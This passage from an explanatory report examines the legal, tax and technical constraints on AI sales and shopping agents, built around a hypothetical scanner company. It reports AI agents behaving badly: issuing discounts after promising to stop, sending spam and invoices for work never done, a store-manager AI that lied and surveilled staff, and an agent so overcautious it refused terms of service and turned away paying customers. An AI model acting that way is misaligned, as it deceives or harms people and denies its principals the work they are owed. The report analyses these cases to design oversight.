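| Directing activities to consumers | No | Probably met, but its customers are warehouses |
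| Establishment in data protection law | In practice, yes, though one may be enough | Not met, unless it hires the employee in Leipzig |
| Offering goods to people, or monitoring them | No | Arguable |

A German warehouse buys for its business, so it cannot use the consumer rule. Because the company is based outside the EU, Brussels Ia mostly leaves the warehouse's claim to Germany's own rules. These let the warehouse bring a contract claim in the place where the company had to perform the disputed duty. If that duty was to hand the scanners to a carrier, that place may be Ohio rather than Germany. German courts can also hear a claim against a foreign company that has assets in Germany, if the dispute has enough connection with the country. A server the company owns in a Frankfurt data centre would count as an asset, but rented cloud capacity would not.

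A worker burned in a German solvent room has an easier route, because German courts can hear claims for wrongs that cause injury in Germany. The worker need not show that the company had staff or a branch there, or that anyone in Ohio meant to sell there. But if the company has no assets in Germany, the worker must ask an American court to enforce the judgment, and that court will check whether the German court had jurisdiction over the company by American standards.

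## Constraints that deployers build into agents

The scanner company can change what its AI agent is able to do, but it cannot change the rules that hold it to the agent's bargains or let a distant state tax it. No single constraint addresses every legal risk. A working price limit would have saved the company $25,000 on the 200 scanners, but it would not have prevented the worker's burns in the solvent room.

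### Price limits and spending caps

The company's 15% limit was only a sentence in the AI agent's instructions. A language model generates each reply from those instructions and the customer's messages together, so a persistent customer can sometimes get it to exceed the limit. A check outside the model isn't affected by what the customer writes. To place an order, the agent sends the ordering system a product, a quantity and a price, and ordinary code that never receives the chat rejects any scanner price below $425.

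The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had no such check. For about a month that spring, a Claude model ran a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout in the company's San Francisco office. It had instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and it could change the checkout prices itself. It sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discount codes to staff who asked for them. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to the codes, but was offering them again within days. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, a mistake that a limit on discounts would not catch.

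Rules that an AI agent writes for itself are no more reliable. Someone had to remind Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop, of the attendance policy it had written before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

In the second phase of its experiment, described in *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what each item had cost, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agent still had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to make its purchases. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considered the required procedures among its most effective changes, though they tended to raise prices and lengthen waits. The experiment does not show how much each constraint contributed, because the model, tools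 and instructions all changed, and staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" to approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the business lost the full price of an item with each refund or credit. The scanner company's check should therefore cover refunds and credits as well as prices.

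AI buying agents have done better with simple budgets. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI models bargained with each other over consumer goods, and no buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. That limit is easy to respect because the buyer could afford the goods without bargaining. The paper found other faults, such as agents that kept bargaining after the seller had clearly stated its lowest price.

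The timing of a price check also affects its legal value. If the scanner company's agent writes "agreed, $300 each" and the ordering system rejects the order a second later, the buyer can argue that the contract formed in the chat. The agent should therefore check each price before quoting it, and the company should tell customers that only its order confirmation makes a sale binding. The company should also cap total discounts per day, because a trick that works once will probably work in every chat that night. Desai and Riedl note that AI agents' speed could let them make mistakes more often, and at greater cost, than people do.

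### Narrow credentials

A language model on its own only produces text. It can act because the deployer connects it to other programs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed formats for requests and replies. In Desai and Riedl's account, the deployer's software tells the model which interfaces exist and what information each one needs. The model then writes a request in that format, and separate software intercepts the text, carries out the request and returns the result.

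The deployer decides what the AI agent can access. The scanner company could let its agent look up stock and submit orders, but not e-mail strangers, pay refunds above $100 or delete records. Without e-mail, the agent could not have written to warehouses in Montana, and the company would have avoided both the libel and the dispute about jurisdiction. PocketOS lost its database because a key within the agent's reach allowed the deletion, so these limits have to cover every key the agent might find.

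Desai and Riedl expect these interfaces to restrain AI agents better than the fear of penalties restrains people. In one of their examples, a shopper named Marla asks an AI agent for the best phonograph under $500. It finds one at $399 and asks her before buying. Her bank can alert her to any charge above $250, and she can contest the payment afterwards. They add that no agent can buy anything without the seller's cooperation.

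Their argument is weaker for shopping agents that use a browser. In Forter's count, four-fifths of the agents' orders went through ordinary web pages, where an agent can do whatever the page lets a shopper do. The argument is stronger for the scanner company's agent, which can reach the company's systems only through connections the company provides.

An experiment by the research company Bottleneck Labs shows that a spending cap without narrow credentials does not stop agents from sending spam or false invoices. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. The models spent about $360 of their combined $2,100 on purchases and earned nothing, but they sent 2,797 spam e-mails and billed strangers $12,431. Qwen 3.8 sent most of the invoices, for work it had not done, after e-mail providers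 blocked its messages. Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices. Few businesses would give an AI agent such an open instruction, but a better one would not have made the cap more effective, because sending a false invoice costs almost nothing. The models also used about $2,800 of computing, which the $300 budgets did not cover.

### Human approval

A deployer can have its ordering system hold an order until an employee releases it. If the employee costs $40 an hour and spends five minutes on each order, each review costs about $3.33. That is trivial for a $10,000 order of 20 scanners, but it exceeds the $2 profit on a $20 charging cable sold at a 10% margin. The scanner company would sensibly review only orders above a certain sum or discount. A rule that held any order above $20,000 would have held the sale of 200 scanners at $300 each for review.

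The legal effect of the review depends on which rule is in play and on where the reviewer sits.

| Rule | Routine approval by staff in Ohio | Approval by an employee in the customer's country or state |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Helps, if customers know that no sale exists before approval | Same |
| Apparent authority | Helps, if customers know that the AI agent cannot approve a sale | Same |
| Negligence | Helps little unless the reviewer reads the chat | Same |
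| Tax treaty with Germany | Changes nothing, because the AI agent alone is not a dependent agent | Creates a permanent establishment |
| Income tax in California | Helps to protect the orders, but not after-sale help | Removes the federal protection |

A quick click in Ohio to approve a deal probably satisfies Public Law 86-272, the federal limit on state income tax, as well as a careful review would. The same click does not help the company under the German treaty, and it might not help even if an employee in Leipzig had settled the deal.

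Having an employee in Leipzig approve every order gives the company a presence in Germany, which the AI agent alone did not. If the employee were in Los Angeles, the company would lose its protection from Californian income tax. It could also become taxable there even if its sales were below the state's threshold, because California also counts a company's payroll and the business it transacts in the state.

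Review helps least with the false certificate. A reviewer who sees only a quantity and a price has no reason to stop an order for a solvent room at full price. If the company also has the reviewer read the chat, and the reviewer carelessly misses the false statement, the worker can point to a human wrongdoer. The company would then be vicariously liable for the reviewer's carelessness, even if it had chosen and tested the software carefully.

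### Notices and logs

Notices of an agent's limits mainly address contract and apparent authority risks. They work best when the software enforces the same limits, since automatically confirming a sale at 40% off undermines a notice that caps discounts at 15%.

The company could also use a notice for safety questions, stating that only the data sheet lists the scanner's certificates.

A log records the AI agent's instructions, its messages, the requests it sent to other systems and any human approvals. It can prove the agreed price or show that a customer tried to override the instructions. It can also help the company in a tax audit by showing that staff in Ohio set the price limits. A seller that cannot separate its chats with New Yorkers from its other chats may pay New York tax on more than its New York activity, so the log should record where each customer is.

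A company's logs can also help people who sue it. If they contain a customer's complaint about a scorched battery, the next person burned can argue that someone should have read it. The company can reduce that risk by having software alert an employee to any message about heat, smoke or injury. This is better than deleting logs quickly, which would destroy the company's other evidence and which a court might hold against it.

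### Signed payment mandates

Price limits and credentials protect the deployer, but the other party cannot see them, as with the warehouse's private limit of $50,000.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are records that the buyer signs cryptographically so others can check who signed them and whether anyone has altered them. Google said that more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a linked Payment Mandate for the money, each with a receipt.

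A buyer who is present signs for the finished basket, while one who wants the AI agent to shop alone signs "open" mandates in advance, with conditions attached. According to the payments company Eco, the payment conditions can include a budget, a list of payees, a range of dates and a maximum number of purchases. The checkout conditions can list the permitted sellers and goods.

Suppose the warehouse's manager signs an open mandate to buy scanners from the Ohio company by the end of December, for up to $50,000 in total. The manager's AI agent agrees to buy 200 scanners at $300 each, and the scanner company creates a checkout for $60,000. The agent presents the Payment Mandate to the business that holds the warehouse's payment details. That business finds that the total exceeds the budget and refuses to release a credential. If the agent had agreed to buy 160 scanners for $48,000, it would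 have received the credential and passed it to the scanner company with the Checkout Mandate. The scanner company would then have checked that the mandate matched its checkout and taken the payment.

The mandates and receipts become evidence if the warehouse later denies the order. PayPal adds that a Payment Mandate can show the card issuer that an AI agent was involved and whether a person was present, without changing how the payment is routed. A merchant might therefore win a dispute that it would lose with only a valid login as evidence.

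A mandate proves less about the bargain itself. If the scanner company's agent offered scanners at $5 by mistake, the order would still fall within the buyer's budget. According to the documentation of *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, the protocol provides proof of the user's intent in place of guesses based on the agent's actions, but a manager who signs for "warehouse equipment, up to $50,000" has expressed little intent about scanners. The signature also doesn't show that the manager had the power to commit the warehouse.

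OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. When a shopper buys through ChatGPT, Stripe can issue a payment token that works only for one merchant and only up to a set amount, and the merchant remains the seller. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved AI agents sign their requests to a merchant's website so the merchant can tell them from other automated visitors. Visa also launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

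The Visa signature mainly identifies the agent, and the Stripe token limits what it can spend. A seller cannot see everything the buyer authorised from either one alone. Merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange that information today. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is working on a common way for them to see it, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, so a small seller will probably leave the choice to its payment provider.

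### Indemnities and insurance

Some errors will get past every limit, and a deployer can try to shift the resulting losses to another party through an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse someone else's loss. The scanner company could ask its developer to indemnify it if the AI agent departs from the documents the company supplied, such as by inventing a certificate. Standard terms usually cap what the developer owes instead, and a company that pays $30,000 a year has little bargaining power to change them. Even if the developer agreed to an indemnity, it could pay no more than its assets allowed.

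Ordinary liability insurance would once have covered much of the worker's claim without mentioning AI. But Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise out of generative AI. If the scanner company's policy had that exclusion, the company would probably have to pay the worker's $400,000 itself. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover claims against directors and claims over professional mistakes.

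Specialist insurers, by contrast, have started to cover AI risks. In 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began to offer cover for AI systems that perform worse than they did when the insurer assessed them. This suits a company whose chatbot deteriorates after an update. It would be less useful to the scanner company if its agent had always invented one certificate in every thousand answers, because the false reply would then be part of the agent's normal performance.

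Insurers may come to require other constraints as a condition of cover, much as fire insurers require sprinklers. This is an inference from other kinds of insurance, but an insurer pricing the scanner company's risk would want to know whether the price check runs outside the model and who reads the safety complaints.

### Designing around tax and jurisdiction

Businesses have changed how they sell to avoid a legal presence. When other states copied New York's 2008 law on paid referrals, Amazon responded by ending its referral programme in several of them, including California in 2011. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked readers in Europe. No business appears to have said publicly that it redesigned an AI agent for such reasons, so the likely changes at the scanner company are inferences from what each would cost and save.

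The easiest change is to approve orders outside the customer's state, as Public Law 86-272 requires. An ordering system in Ohio can check and confirm every sale, and keeping the AI agent off servers in California costs almost nothing.

Dropping after-sale chat is more expensive. At $600,000 of Californian sales, the company is probably below the income tax threshold and would gain nothing by dropping it. At $1.2 million it could save about $10,600 a year, only 8.84% of its Californian profit. It would lose more than it saved if removing the chat cost it more than about 9% of its sales there. Replacing the chat with a fixed page of questions and answers would keep the protection and some of the customers. The company might also decide to keep the chat and pay the tax.

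Blocking a region makes sense only where the company sells little. Refusing German orders to avoid German courts would give up $300,000 of profit a year. In Nigeria, the 2020 order could make a foreign seller taxable on sales of under $20,000. Those sales would earn the scanner company less than $2,000, and a tax return could easily cost more. Blocking shipping addresses in the ordering system would be more reliable than instructing the agent, which would have to guess where each customer was.

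The company should also keep renting ordinary cloud capacity in Frankfurt, because its own server there would probably be a permanent establishment. Even if Germany taxed the server as if it were the seller, the extra cost would be about $21,600 a year after American tax credits. That is enough to sway a company undecided between renting and buying, but not one with a strong technical reason to own the machine.

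An agent's power to hire deserves the tightest limit. Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors, according to the OECD incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, formally employs its staff, so a completed hire could have given the company an employee in Afghanistan. Software alone seldom creates a presence under rules that require people, but an agent can help meet that requirement by recruiting salespeople or signing up commission partners.

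### Who has a reason to build limits?

If the law attributes every act of an AI agent to its deployer, the deployer pays for the agent's errors and has a reason to prevent them. Suppose the price check costs the scanner company $1,000 to add and would prevent a possible loss of $25,000. The check is worth adding if the chance of such an order is above 4%. Customers cannot add the check, so leaving them with the loss would result in fewer checks. Desai and Riedl argue that if principals could keep the profitable contracts made by their human representatives and disown the rest, outsiders would bear the cost of bad deals and could never rely on anyone's representative.

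Negligence law adds to the pressure to constrain agents. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions have made such harm foreseeable, so a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, will test a similar question about a developer. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

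Rules that count only humans can instead give a company a legal reason to remove people who might catch an agent's errors. If the scanner company employs a reviewer in Leipzig, Germany may tax its profits, but that claim disappears if the company dismisses the reviewer. The company can be vicariously liable for a reviewer's carelessness but not for the software's. An employee who reads the chats may also give the company knowledge that makes a later false statement look like fraud.

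The effect is real but limited, because the company can move the reviewer's job from Leipzig to Ohio instead of eliminating it. Ohio is six hours behind Germany, so an order placed in Hamburg at nine in the morning would wait until three in the afternoon. That delay is tolerable for most orders of scanners. The gap in vicarious liability is harder to design around, and it is the better reason for judging AI agents by the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose.

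Strict attribution also works only if deployers notice their losses. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that its stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker one did and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet of 28 people whom both models had represented in different runs, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices. A deployer might therefore tell its agent to "negotiate hard" and never notice that the instruction had not protected it.

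Limits can also be too tight. In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which three leading models ran five real businesses each. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each business had $1,000 and rules that banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total before computing costs. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but made no sales. It refused to accept websites' terms of service, asked for human help 21 times, and read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers it could have served in time. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, mostly because of advertising.

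Three days and five businesses per model are too few to rank the models, but they show that the agent with the lowest losses can be one that does no business. The scanner company faces a milder version of this problem. If a scanner costs it $280, the sale at $300 still earned $4,000, and a rigid floor of $425 might have sent the buyer to a competitor. Referring such offers to an employee instead of refusing them keeps the sale possible.

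Deployers bear the cost of lost sales, so attribution in contract gives them a reason to strike this balance. The case for attribution is less clear for accidents, because a company that pays for every injury but captures only part of the benefit of its agent's answers may switch off answers that customers value. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could impede the use of AI agents if deployers cannot practically manage or insure the risk, and the new exclusions make that warning more credible.

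Approval steps can also become a formality. The AI chief executive in Project Vend refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic noted that the chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. A human manager approving 300 near-identical orders may do no better. Rules that depend only on whether someone approved an order, as Public Law 86-272 appears to, give the company no reason to review orders carefully. A judge or tax inspector who suspects that approval was a formality can ask for the log and check how long each approval took and how many orders the reviewer changed or refused.
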